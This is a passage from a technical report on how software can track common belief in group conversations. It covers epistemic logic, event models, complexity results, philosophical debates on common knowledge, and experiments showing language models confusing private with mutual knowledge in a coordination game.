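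A statement is common belief in a group if it is true in every world reachable from the actual one by following one or more arrows, each belonging to any member. Ana's arrows lead to BC, BD and BE. In each of these worlds Ben is a spy and knows his partner, so his arrows lead only from each world back to itself. No other worlds can be reached, so Ana and Ben have a common belief that Ben is a spy.

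Adding Eve changes the result. One of Ana's arrows leads to BC, where Eve is loyal, and one of Eve's arrows leads from there to AC, where Ben is innocent. This one chain is enough to make Ben's guilt only a mutual belief among the three.

The search never has to visit a world twice, so a program can check a claim about infinitely many levels of belief in a finite number of steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), the running time of this kind of check grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even for statements about common knowledge after public announcements. The next section discusses whether people, with finite minds, really hold beliefs with infinitely many levels.

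### Public statements

*Dynamic epistemic logic* studies how events change the graph. The simplest event is a *public announcement*, such as the failure card turning up in front of all five players. The announcement deletes every world in which the announced statement is false, along with that world's arrows, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

People can also learn from announcements about what someone knows. In a puzzle that spread across the internet in 2015, Cheryl gives Albert and Bernard ten possible dates for her birthday: May 15, 16 and 19, June 17 and 18, July 14 and 16, and August 14, 15 and 17. She whispers the month to Albert and the day to Bernard. Each of their remarks then deletes some worlds:

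1. Albert says that he doesn't know the date and that he knows Bernard doesn't either. The days 18 and 19 each occur only once in the list, so Albert can be sure of this only if the month is neither May nor June. Five dates remain.
2. Bernard says that he now knows. The 14th occurs in both July and August, so it can't be that day. Three dates remain.
3. Albert says that he knows too. August still has two dates and July has one, so the birthday is July 16.

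A tracker can't add every announced sentence to its list of common beliefs. Suppose Ben writes in the games chat, "The games evening has moved to Saturday, and Dan doesn't know." The sentence is true when Ben sends it but false once Dan reads it. Deleting the worlds where the sentence was false when sent gives the right result, because Dan's arrows then lead only to worlds with a Saturday game, which means he now believes the game is on Saturday.

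The rule assumes that announcements are true and that everyone accepts them. If a tracker applied it to Ben's claim that he is loyal, rather than to the fact *that he made the claim*, it would delete the actual world.

### A secret message, step by step

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara plan to meet at a café on Saturday. Let p be the statement that the café is closed that day. The statement is true, but none of them knows whether it is, and it is common belief among them that none of them knows. The graph has two worlds, w where p is true and v where it is false, and each person has arrows from each world to both worlds. The café then texts Ana that it will be closed. It doesn't occur to Ben or Cara that she might have heard anything.

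Deleting v would be wrong, because it would give Ben and Cara the news as well. Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki solved this problem in 1998 by giving events a graph of their own, called an *event model*. Each event has a precondition, which is a statement that must be true for the event to happen. Two events are enough here:

- In event e, Ana gets the text. Its precondition is p.
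- In event f, nothing happens. It can occur in any world.

The actual event is e. Ana's arrow from e leads back to e, because she knows what happened. Ben's and Cara's arrows from e lead to f, because they believe nothing happened. Everyone's arrow from f leads back to f.

A *product update* combines the two graphs:

1. Pair each world with each event whose precondition is true there. This gives w with e, w with f, and v with f. The fourth combination, v with e, drops out because p is false in v.
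2. Give a person an arrow from one pair to another only if they have an arrow between the two worlds and also between the two events.
3. Leave the facts as they were. The actual world is now w with e.

| New world | Is the café closed? | What happened | Ana's arrows lead to | Ben's and Cara's arrows lead to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (w with e, actual) | Yes | Ana got the text | 1 | 2 and 3 |
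| 2 (w with f) | Yes | Nothing | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 (v with f) | No | Nothing | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |

From world 1, Ana's only arrow leads back to world 1, where p is true, so she believes p. Ben's arrows lead to worlds 2 and 3, so he still has no belief about p either way. In both worlds all three people are unsure about p, so Ben wrongly believes that nobody knows whether the café is closed. This is a common belief between him and Cara, because their arrows never lead back to world 1. Ana correctly believes that Ben thinks she doesn't know.

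Other kinds of message need only different events and arrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several, which have these effects in the café example:

| What Ben and Cara make of it | Events | Worlds afterwards | What they then believe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They read the text too, openly | 1 | 1 | The café is closed, and this is common belief |
| They see Ana get a definite answer but can't read it | 2 | 2 | Ana knows whether the café is closed |
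| They notice nothing | 2 | 3 | Nobody knows |
| Each wrongly thinks Ana has secretly learned that the café is open | 3 | 4 | The café is open, and Ana knows it |

Ana reads the same words in every row, but what the others believe about the event varies. A tracker that stores only "Ana believes p" therefore cannot distinguish these situations.

Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, adds a case in which someone standing next to a caller hears the question but not the answer. He warns that designing event models for such situations is difficult. One remedy he describes makes the arrows depend on where people are, so that anyone in the room sees what happens and anyone outside believes that nothing happened. Group chat software could apply the same idea by building the event model for each message from its list of who was present.

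### Beliefs built from what someone last saw

Guang Hu, Tim Miller and Nir Lipovetzky do without this graph of worlds in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*. Their method stores the history of what happened and a rule for what each person can see at each moment. A person believes that something is still as they last saw it, unless they have since seen evidence that it has changed. If Ana remembers a coin on the table and later sees the table bare, she stops believing the coin is there and doesn't know where it is.

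The result is Ana's *justified perspective*, the history as she believes it happened. To find what Ana believes Ben believes, the program applies Ben's rule to Ana's perspective instead of to the real history.

In their main example, a box contains the number 2. Ana looks inside and closes it. Someone hidden then lowers the number to 1, and Ben looks. Ana and Ben can each see when the other is looking, but they never look at the same time. Ana believes the number is 2 and Ben believes it is 1, yet it is common belief between them that it is less than 3. The program works this out in rounds:

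1. It builds each person's perspective. At the end, Ana's contains the number 2 and Ben's contains 1.
2. It applies both people's rules to both perspectives. This adds one new perspective, Ben's as Ana imagines it, which ends with 2.
3. It applies the rules again and finds nothing new, so it stops. The number is below 3 in all three perspectives.

They never had common *knowledge* that the number was below 3, because on this account people know only what they can see at the moment. The example also shows a weakness in the account. Ben doesn't know what Ana saw, but he assumes the number was already 1 when she looked, so he believes that she believes it is 1. People do make this mistake, but a tracker that automatically attributed it to them would often be wrong.

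The method defines three kinds of group belief:

- *Uniform belief*, called mutual belief in the first section, is what holds in every member's perspective.
- *Distributed belief* is what a single imaginary observer would believe if they had seen everything that any member saw.
- *Common belief* is what holds in every perspective once further rounds add no new ones.

A group's distributed belief about a value is based on the most recent observation of that value by any member. Suppose two numbers x and y start as 1 and 2, change to 3 and 4, and end as 5 and 6. One person sees both numbers at the start, another sees only y after the first change, and a third sees only x at the end. The group's distributed belief is that x is 5 and y is 4, which excludes the first person's beliefs that x is 1 and y is 2. Under the usual definition, any member's belief is also a distributed belief of the group,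 but under this one it may not be.

Preferring the latest sighting makes sense for a meeting time, which may have changed, but less so for the identity of the spies, which stays fixed throughout the game. An early clue about the spies may be just as good as a late one.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on *epistemic planning*, the task of finding a sequence of actions that leaves people with particular beliefs. Bolander's example is a father who has to fetch and wrap his daughter's birthday present without her finding out. If she is at home, he has to wrap it at the post office. No benchmark for group belief existed, so Hu and colleagues wrote 17 problems of their own. Seven used the number in the box, and the other ten used Grapevine, in which four people move between two rooms and share or lie about secrets.

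The planner solved all 17 problems. In one of the number problems, the goal was for Ana to believe that 2 is the commonly believed number while Ben believes that 1 is. The planner took 0.12 seconds to find a four-action plan that achieves this. The slowest problem, which took 152 seconds, required everyone to believe that everyone believed Ana's secret, without the secret becoming common belief. In theory, the number of rounds needed to compute common belief can grow exponentially with the length of the history, but in these tests it averaged between 1.65 and 3.5 and never exceeded 5.

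These tests measured whether the planner could find a plan and how much computing it needed. They are good evidence that computing common belief takes few resources for four people and one secret. They do not show whether real people would form these beliefs, and none of the problems involved natural conversation.

### People who miss nothing

If p is true in all the worlds Ana considers possible, so is everything that follows from p. In a possible-worlds model, she therefore believes every consequence of her beliefs, however remote, and every logical truth. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. In the model, Albert and Bernard find Cheryl's birthday without effort, and each can rely on the other to do the same. People don't reason this way, which is probably why the puzzle became so popular online.

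The chapter *Epistemic Logic* gives two common replies to the problem of logical omniscience. One is that the model describes an ideal reasoner. The other is that it describes *implicit* knowledge, meaning what follows from what a person knows, whether or not they have drawn the conclusion. Another approach is to change the model. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, examines two proposals by Jaakko Hintikka and one by Max Cresswell. He argues that both of Hintikka's fail. Cresswell's can be repaired, but the repaired version represents knowledge by sentences, an approach that defenders of possible worlds often criticise.

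The implicit reading seems the most useful for a tracker. The graph then gives an upper limit on what someone could have worked out, and the program has to judge separately whether they did. It can safely assume that Ana has concluded that Ben is a spy, because she needs only one step, but it would be rash to assume that Cara has worked out what Dan's vote implies about his view of Ana.

### How fast the graph grows

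Suppose the café also texts Ben and then Cara, each in secret. Every text adds a copy of each world in which the café is closed. The graph grows from two worlds to three, then five, then nine. After n people have each received a secret text, it has 2^n + 1 worlds. Representing this one fact about the café for a group of ten therefore takes 1,025 worlds.

Many of the possible worlds are useless because no chain of arrows leads to them from the actual world. After the third text, for example, one of the nine worlds is the one in which Ana and Ben got texts but Cara didn't. Nobody considers this world possible, because each person believes that they alone got a text. Only six of the nine worlds can be reached, and with ten people, only 13 of the 1,025.

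In *Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs*, Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale (2026) propose a "pointed update" that keeps only the reachable worlds. They also show how to build the event model from the beliefs that a private message should produce. Their procedure works for goals such as "Ana believes p and Ben believes q" but not for goals that require someone *not* to believe something. A program can also merge worlds that satisfy exactly the same statements in the logic, a step that Bolander considers indispensable in practice. Keeping unrelated facts in separate graphs reduces the number of worlds further. Ten independent yes-or-no questions need 1,024 worlds in one graph but only 20 in total across ten separate graphs.

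Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, proved that checking a statement about the effects of event models is PSPACE-complete. Problems in this class need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time on the hardest ones. An ordinary meeting with a few private asides is unlikely to be that hard to check.

### Planning what to say

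Updating a graph always comes to an end, but searching for a plan may not. For epistemic planning in general, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a plan exists. Even strict limits on the allowed actions do not always help, as results collected by Bolander and a proof from April 2026 show:

| Actions allowed | Deciding whether a plan exists |
| --- | --- |
| Certain simple types, such as public and private announcements | NP-complete |
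| Preconditions about facts only; actions change beliefs but not facts | PSPACE-complete |
| Preconditions about facts only; actions may also change facts | Possible, but the cost rises steeply with the nesting of beliefs in the goal |
| Preconditions may mention beliefs, but not beliefs about beliefs; actions change no facts | Impossible in general |

*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settled the last row, which had been an open question. The proof uses a puzzle about tiles, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another on the bottom. To solve it, one must line up tiles, with repeats allowed, so that the full string along the top matches the one along the bottom. No program can decide for every set of tiles whether this is possible. Achilleos constructs actions that first lay out tiles as chains of worlds and then strip matching symbols from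 the ends. A plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so no program can decide in every case whether a plan exists.

The case in that row is uncomfortably close to ordinary conversation. If Ben sincerely tells Ana that the café is closed, the precondition is that he believes it, and telling her doesn't change whether it is closed. But the long chains of worlds in the proof don't resemble a conversation, so the result doesn't show that realistic cases are hard.

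An assistant can also avoid the problem by looking only a few turns ahead, which leaves finitely many sequences of replies to check. Or it can drop all beliefs nested beyond a fixed depth after each message. With a finite number of people and facts, this leaves finitely many distinct states, so the search must end. However, the assistant will occasionally give a wrong answer when a later message depends on a level it has dropped. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* (2023) surveys other restrictions, including limits on the shape of event models and stronger logics for beliefs.

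### When someone has to change their mind

The logic fails at the natural next step in the café example. After the first secret text, Ben believes that nobody knows whether the café is closed. Ana then tells everyone that she knows it is closed. The rule for public announcements removes worlds 2 and 3, because Ana doesn't know it in either of them. All of Ben's arrows led to those two worlds, so he has none left. Since there are now no worlds he considers possible, every statement is true in all of them. In this logic, he therefore believes everything, including that the café is both open and closed.

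The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a basic limitation of these logics, and the usual remedy is to rank worlds by plausibility. A person believes whatever is true in the worlds they find most plausible. Van Benthem, in *Dynamic logic for belief revision*, treats a change of mind as a change in this ranking. Baltag and Smets (2016) also rank possible events, and their update gives new information priority over old beliefs. Ben would at first consider the secret text possible but far-fetched. When Ana speaks, it becomes the most plausible explanation, and he believes her.

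Always giving priority to new information suits a group of honest friends, but in the spy game it would make Cara believe whoever spoke last. The logic can represent different attitudes to a statement, such as trusting it fully, accepting it for now, or doubting it while keeping it in mind, but something else has to determine which one Cara takes towards Ben. Hu and colleagues' method avoids the breakdown more simply, by replacing the old sighting with the new one, although a sighting is much easier to trust than a remark.

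### From talk to formulas

All of these methods assume that someone has already decided what an utterance meant and who noticed it. Suppose Cara writes in the group chat, "So where are we going instead?" Nobody has mentioned the café, but the question suggests that she knows it is closed and assumes that the others do too. A program has to recognise this before it can choose a precondition or draw an arrow. These logics also have no natural notion of a speaker, an observation by the logician Andreas Herzig that Schlögl and colleagues repeat. A designer can require that Ben believes what he tells Ana, but nothing in the event model identifies him as the speaker.

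A language model can do the translation, as PDDL-MIND did for the FANToM conversations, but the logic cannot catch a translation error. If the program wrongly marks Ben as absent when the café's message arrives, the product update will correctly derive a whole set of false beliefs for him, including beliefs about what Ana and Cara know. Researchers have also applied a logic based on evidence to recorded dialogue, as described in the section on recording what a group has accepted.

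## Nested beliefs or a separate record for the group

A program can use a graph of possible worlds to check infinitely many levels of belief in a finite number of steps, but people don't store such a graph in their heads. Philosophers disagree about how people track shared beliefs instead, and the answer affects how to design a tracker. The tracker could infer what a group believes from nested beliefs about individuals, or keep a separate record for the group.

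The dispute starts from an argument with three premises:

1. People can coordinate only on what they commonly believe.
2. Common belief has endlessly many levels.
3. Finite minds and machines can hold only a few levels.

Together these imply that people can never coordinate, yet they meet for lunch and carry sofas downstairs. Something in the argument must be wrong.

### Why coordination seems to need every level

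In his survey *Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) borrows an example that makes the first premise attractive. A professor offers every student $10 if they all write down the same US state, other than the one they are in, without communicating. She then tells the class that she grew up in Maine, and "Maine" becomes the obvious answer.

Suppose she instead whispers this to each student as a secret. Everyone now knows where the professor grew up, but each student thinks nobody else does and has little reason to write "Maine". She could also tell each student that she has told everyone, but that each of the others thinks nobody else knows. Then everyone knows that everyone knows, but each student still expects the others to write something else. The professor can keep adding levels in this way, but the whispers never seem to work as well as the announcement.

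Rubinstein (1989) expressed the idea mathematically in *The Electronic Mail Game*. A later version by Stephen Morris has simpler payoffs, which fit a story about a café. The café is equally likely to be open or closed, and Ana and Ben must each decide whether to go.

| Choices | Café closed | Café open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both stay home | 0 each | 0 each |
| One goes alone | −2 for the one who goes, 0 for the other | −2 for the one who goes, 0 for the other |
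| Both go | −2 each | 1 each |

Only Ana finds out whether the café is open. If it is, her computer automatically emails Ben's, his replies, hers confirms the reply, and so on. Each email has the same chance of getting lost, say 10%, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Ana and Ben then each learn only how many emails their own computer sent.

Even if the café is open, going is worthwhile only if the other person is more than two-thirds likely to go. With probability q that they go, the expected payoff is q − 2(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 2/3. The reasoning then runs as follows:

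1. If Ana's computer sent nothing, the café is closed and she stays home.
2. If Ben's computer sent nothing, either the café is closed or Ana's first email got lost. The first explanation is ten times as likely, so he stays home.
3. If Ana's computer sent one email, either that email got lost or Ben's reply did. The odds are 10 to 9 that it was her email, because his reply could get lost only if hers had arrived. There is therefore a 53% chance that Ben is staying home for the reason in step 2. That leaves at most a 47% chance that he goes, which is too low, so Ana stays home.
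4. If Ben's computer sent one email, either that reply got lost or Ana's next email did. The odds are the same as in step 3, so he stays home too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of emails. A more reliable network doesn't help, because the earlier of the two emails that might have been lost is always slightly more likely to be the lost one. Ana and Ben never go to the café, although they could sensibly go if it were common belief that the café was open.

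An older version of the problem, called *coordinated attack*, concerns two generals on separate hills. They win only if they attack together, and their messengers have to cross the enemy's camp. Halpern and Moses proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge* that simultaneous action requires common knowledge, and that common knowledge is impossible when communication is not guaranteed.

### Coordinating without common belief

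These results are hard to reconcile with how people behave. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) imagines the generals explaining to their queen that seventeen messages weren't enough. In experiments with similar set-ups, many people do the equivalent of attacking after a few messages. A theory that called them irrational would also have to call much everyday cooperation irrational, since it has the same structure, and that would be odd.

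Lederman blames the proof's background assumption that the generals commonly believe they are rational. The proof also requires them to be rational, meaning that neither attacks unless he believes the other will. If both attack, each therefore believes that both are attacking. If each also believes that the other is rational, each believes that the other believes this. Common belief in rationality extends this reasoning to every level, so any attack is commonly believed.

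Without that assumption, the chain can stop. For any finite number of levels, Lederman constructs a case in which the generals are rational, believe this of each other to that many levels, and attack without a common belief that they will. A general who has received his fourth message might think that his colleague has received three, and that any sensible person would attack after three. He can admit that the higher levels of belief are missing and still attack. This answer is convincing because it is much easier to doubt that two people believe in each other's rationality at every level than that they can coordinate after a few messages.

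Small changes to the email game also make coordination possible. Rubinstein noticed that a fixed limit on the number of emails is enough. Suppose the exchange always stops after Ben's first reply. If Ben gets Ana's email, he knows his reply has a 90% chance of arriving, well above two-thirds. He can go to the café, and Ana can go if she gets the reply. Real conversations always end, so they resemble this version more than the original.

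Another change is to replace certainty with a high probability. Economists say that someone *p-believes* a statement if they give it a probability of at least p. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that for some values of p, players with common p-belief about the game and about each other's rationality can coordinate after finitely many emails. The first premise is therefore too strong. Common belief makes coordination easy to justify, but people can often coordinate without it.

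### Deriving the levels from one public event

The other two premises suggest that common belief takes up infinite space, and the psychologist Herbert Clark objected to it in 1996 because it would need an infinitely large mental capacity. But people hold infinitely many beliefs without effort. Lederman writes in his survey that, for every number n above zero, he believes that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly n times. All of these beliefs follow from his single belief that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus.

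Stalnaker even argues that endless levels are easier to represent than, say, six. In the graphs of the previous section, a single world with everyone's arrows leading back to it is enough to represent common belief. Representing someone who believes a statement at six levels but not at the seventh requires a chain of seven arrows leading to a world where the statement is false. Lederman doubts that this proves much about minds, because leaving more possibilities open doesn't obviously take more effort. For example, he has no idea how many creatures live on other planets, and leaving every number open takes him no effort. Stalnaker's argument still holds up well as a point about computer storage.

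Common belief then needs a counterpart to "nobody has ever seen Santa Claus". David Lewis proposed one in *Convention*, where he derived all the levels from one publicly observable state of affairs. Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, sets out his three conditions. Applied to the professor's announcement, they are:

1. Everyone has reason to believe that she made the announcement.
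2. The announcement indicates to everyone that she grew up in Maine.
3. The announcement indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe she made it.

An event *indicates* something to a person if having reason to believe the event happened would give them reason to believe that thing. The first two conditions give each student reason to believe that the professor grew up in Maine. The first and third give each student reason to believe that the others have reason to believe she made the announcement. If the students can also assume that their classmates draw the same conclusions from the announcement, each has reason to believe that the others have reason to believe she grew up in Maine. Repeating this last step gives every further level. A whisper fails the third condition because hearing it gives a student no reason to believe that anyone else did.

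The assumption that everyone draws the same conclusions matters. Namachivayam complains that Lewis was vague about it, and Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden made it an explicit fourth condition in 2003. In the spy game, a newcomer who hasn't read the rules may see the failure card and not realise that there must be a spy on the team. Everyone has then seen the card, but it isn't common belief that the team includes a spy. A tracker should therefore record what each witness concludes from an event as well as who saw it.

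Clark and Catherine Marshall gave a related account in 1981. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes Clark's later version as one in which people use the shared basis to infer a shortened chain of beliefs. The chain may have only a few steps, such as Ana knowing that Ben knows.

*Fixed-point definitions* express the same idea as a loop. A statement p is public if some situation implies both p and that everyone knows the situation obtains. In an example from the philosopher Jane Heal, two diners overhear a loud quarrel at the next table, and one grimaces at the other. The situation includes both the quarrel and the diners' awareness of the situation, so it implies that each knows about the quarrel, that each knows the other knows, and so on. Later, one diner drops a piece of potato and hopes her companion hasn't noticed.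 He has, but politely pretends he hasn't. Both know about the potato, but she doesn't know that he knows, so it isn't public between them.

Namachivayam prefers a fixed-point definition because Lewis's single event is sufficient but not necessary. People can have different evidence for each level. For example, Ana might know about a cancelled meeting from an email and Ben from a notice on the door, and each might learn what the other knows from other evidence.

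These accounts explain why a tracker can store a common belief as one entry instead of storing every level of nested belief. They also suggest recording in that entry the event that led to the belief, who witnessed the event, and what it meant to each witness.

### The sailboat objection

Lederman (2017) argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that common belief can fail even for perfect reasoners looking at the same thing. In his example, Roman and Columba are on a game show and can see each other's faces. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with one whose mast is 300 cm. If both press a button when the new mast is taller than the old one, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses it alone, or when the new mast isn't taller, pays $100. It is plainly public that the new mast is taller than 100 cm.

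But nobody judges height perfectly, and neither player knows exactly how tall the mast looks to the other. If it looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows, it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. He also knows that if it did, then for all *she* knew, it would look 298 cm tall to him. Each step lowers the height by another centimetre, so after 200 steps it reaches 100 cm. Roman and Columba therefore lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Lederman argues that similar reasoning rules out common belief, and suggests that people never have common knowledge or common belief.

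This is a more serious objection than Clark's, because better memory or faster reasoning wouldn't help. It also applies to fixed-point definitions, since these imply that perfect reasoners would have common knowledge of anything public.

Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept that common knowledge fails here but argue that Lewis's account still holds. Lewis's conditions concern reasons to believe, and a person can have good reason to believe a statement without being able to rule out that it is false. Roman can't exclude a height of 299 cm. If that were the height, Columba would have reason to believe that the mast was between 298 and 300 cm. But Roman has no reason to believe that it *is* 299 cm, so he can't take the next step down. The chain of possibilities runs down to 100 cm, but at every level both players still have reason to believe that the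 mast is taller than 100 cm.

Bozdag and Roy support this with a formal model showing that both things can be true at once, but they simply assume that the players' shared view of the stage meets Lewis's conditions. Their answer still suits a tracker, which deals with reasonable expectations much more often than with certainty. The plausibility rankings in the previous section likewise leave less likely possibilities open.

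A simpler reply is to stop counting after a few levels. Lederman's survey discusses the view that something is public when people know it to four levels. A defender of this view can say that the professor's more elaborate whispers fail because the students can't follow them, or doubt that their classmates can. Some evidence supports this, as people in one study did no better than chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes. Lederman finds the reply appealing and notes that philosophers have rarely discussed it.

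Two levels are enough for many cases in conversation. The quarrel and potato examples differ at the second level, because the diner who dropped the potato doesn't know that her companion saw it. Common belief in Ben's guilt also fails at the second level among Ana, Ben and Eve. But a program that checked only a fixed number of levels would count a sufficiently elaborate set of secrets as public. It is safer for the program to limit how many levels it works out for each reply, and to use its record of events to decide what is public.

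### Representing "we" directly

Some psychologists think that people usually skip nested beliefs. Shteynberg, Hirsh and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of collective mind*, argue that someone looking at a tree with a friend can represent that "we are aware of this tree". The thought has a group as its subject, and the person doesn't build it from "I know that you know that I know". Nested reasoning takes attention and always leaves doubt about the next level, whereas a group perspective lets people act with confidence.

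One review distinguishes a group's awareness of the world from its awareness of itself, as in "we are aware that we like this tree". According to the review, the first kind supports cooperation that benefits each individual, and the second can support cooperation that leaves an individual worse off. People are especially likely to take a group perspective when they receive the same information at the same time. They then give that information more weight, feel closer to one another and cooperate more.

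This evidence suggests that shared experience has effects of its own. It is weaker evidence that people don't use nested beliefs, because the same effects could come from a quick inference that the other person has noticed too. The two accounts are also compatible. People may use "we saw it" as a shortcut, while Lewis's conditions describe when that shortcut is reliable.

The main objection is that the representation of "we" exists in one person's head. Shteynberg and colleagues accept that it can be inaccurate, and the confidence it brings can then make things worse. Thomason reports a similar, earlier worry from the linguists Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, that it is always possible that people are mistaken when they assume mutual knowledge. In the games chat, Ana announces the seven o'clock start after Cara has put her phone away. Ana may think "we all know it's at seven", while Cara's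 idea of what the group knows doesn't include a time.

In this report's notation, Ana's mistake is that B_i C_G p holds but C_G p does not. A tracker with a single record labelled "what we believe" can't represent this mistake. To do so, a tracker must store its own estimate of what the group believes, plus each participant's estimate wherever there is reason to think the two differ.

Ye and colleagues built a simulation on this principle. No agent has access to the common ground itself. Each keeps a number between −1 and +1 for every competing item of information, such as rival slang words, to represent how certain it is that others know that item. At each step, one agent presents an item to a neighbour, who accepts or rejects it. If the response gets lost, the first agent has to interpret the silence.

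Sometimes the whole population converged on the same common ground, and sometimes it split into clusters, each with its own. Agreement was most likely when senders often missed responses and took silence as rejection. When they took silence as acceptance and had many items to choose from, most agents ended up with unrelated ideas of what was common. These are simulated agents, not people, but the results show that beliefs about what a group shares can diverge without anyone lying.

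### Two early systems for pairs

Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos*, built a system that keeps both nested beliefs and a separate record for the group. From video of two people in a room, it tracks "five minds": one for each person, one for each person's estimate of the other, and a common mind. Each mind is a list of objects and their properties, such as location.

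The input is video and depth data, from which software extracts the people's positions, poses and gaze directions, along with the objects around them. The system then works in three steps:

1. It divides the video into segments and groups these into events.
2. It classifies each event as no communication, attention following (one person watches what the other is looking at) or joint attention (both attend to something and know that they are doing so).
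3. For every object in each of the five minds, it predicts whether the object appears, disappears, changes or stays the same.

Fan and colleagues recorded 88 videos with 12 participants, about 73 minutes in all. They used 62 for training and validation and 26 for testing. Volunteers labelled the events and belief changes by hand, with the help of footage from glasses the participants wore.

The results were modest. The system's F1 scores, averaged over the four kinds of change, were 0.43 and 0.44 for the two individual minds, 0.35 for each estimate of the other person, and 0.30 for the common mind. Random guessing scored about 0.10, but a program that always predicted no change would score about 0.25 on the common mind, because it almost never changes. The system had therefore learned only a little about the common mind, the distinctive part of its design.

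The labels also show a problem with changing the common mind only during joint attention. In one video, a man puts a teddy bear on a desk and leaves, and a second man hides it in a bag. If both had been looking at the bear on the desk beforehand, the common mind would still have it there after the second man moved it. That can't be a common belief, because the second man knows where the bear is. It could be an assumption he goes along with, since he later pretends not to know what happened. A group record therefore needs either a rule for removing an entry when one member privately stops believing it, or a label showing that it stores what people accept rather than what they believe.

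*MindDial* (Qiu, Zhu and Zheng, 2023) extended the idea to written conversation. It used a task called MutualFriend, in which two people each have a private list of friends with details such as hobbies and schools, and chat until they find the one friend on both lists.

The program reads the conversation and the current speaker's list. After each message, it estimates how far each name, hobby or other detail has entered or left two records, one of the speaker's own beliefs and one of the speaker's estimate of the partner's beliefs. It adds up these changes over the conversation. If Ben asks about yo-yoing and nobody on Ana's list does it, yo-yoing enters her estimate of Ben's beliefs but not the record of her own beliefs. When she replies that she knows nobody who does it, yo-yoing leaves her estimate of Ben's beliefs.

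The program then uses the gap between the two records to predict which details the speaker will mention next. Qiu and colleagues call this prediction "common belief", though it isn't common belief in the logical sense. The prediction influences the wording of the next message, and a separate component decides whether to keep talking, stop or choose a friend. Qiu and colleagues trained three kinds of language model on 4,922 successful conversations in which they had labelled the belief changes.

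The models tracked these changes fairly well, with F1 scores between 62 and 77, compared with 33 for guessing. But when two copies of a model talked to each other, they found the mutual friend in only 7% to 11% of games. Models that used both records succeeded slightly more often than those that used only one, though the differences were generally smaller than the variation between training runs. MindDial is therefore evidence that a program can learn to keep both records, but it is weaker evidence that keeping them leads to good conversation.

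Neither system would be easy to extend to a group. Tracking two people takes five minds, but by the counts in the first section, five people would take 51 and ten would take 1,113. Keeping a common mind only for the whole group reduces these to 26 and 101 but leaves out what the two spies share. Training data would be another difficulty, because Fan and colleagues' labels contained only 204 changes to the common mind, and in a larger group those examples would have to cover many combinations of people. MindDial also chooses its words using the gap with one partner, while a speaker with four listeners has four gaps that may call for different messages.

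### When models mistake private knowledge for mutual knowledge

Newer language models have no explicit set of minds like these. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues tested whether these models can still keep private and mutual knowledge apart in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (July 2026). Their Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task gives two copies of a model different professions and the same four words. To win, both must choose the same word without communicating. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

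A *Schelling point* is a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to find it obvious. Here it depends on who knows what:

| Condition | What the players know | Expected word | Games in which both chose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric | Each knows the other's profession | "stitches" | Nearly 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro; under half for most models |
| Asymmetric | The tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | "scalpel" | Nearly 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro; around 20–30% for most models |
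| Zero knowledge | Neither knows the other's profession | "bicycle" | 10–30% for most models when told to consider what the other player knows; almost none otherwise |

Fourteen models each played ten scenarios in all three conditions. The researchers repeated each game with three prompts, which asked for an immediate answer, step-by-step reasoning, or reasoning about what the other player knew, for 90 games per model and 1,260 in total. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble in the zero-knowledge condition unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge.

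In the asymmetric condition, the player who knew more usually caused the failure. The tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches", although the surgeon could not have known that a tailor was involved. The models rarely lost track of their own player's knowledge, but they often ignored or misstated their partner's. One model playing the tailor wrote, contrary to the prompt, that the surgeon knew the tailor's profession. Rocca and colleagues describe such errors as conflating private knowledge with mutual knowledge. In other games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose the wrong word.

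To avoid these mistakes, the tailor only needs to remember that the surgeon doesn't know who the tailor is. That is a belief about one other person's knowledge, and the prompt includes it explicitly, so the mistakes have little to do with endlessly nested beliefs.

The exact scores deserve some caution. The zero-knowledge condition counts "bicycle" as correct because it is unrelated to either profession. But "stitches" is the only word connected with two of the other words, so two strangers might reasonably choose it instead. Two of the ten scenarios are nearly identical, with a tailor and a surgeon in both. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best player, also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning. No humans played for comparison. Of the 14 models, 12 were open-weight with 1 to 31 billion parameters, so the low scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

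The task is also easier than a group conversation because it has only two players and the prompt tells each of them who knows what. Participants in a group chat have to work this out from who was present and how people respond. So do the players in the four-person game described in the section on choosing words, where the common ground is not announced. An assistant that makes the tailor's mistake in a group chat would add something one person told it privately to the record of what everyone knows, and might then mention it in front of the others.

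## Recording what a group has accepted

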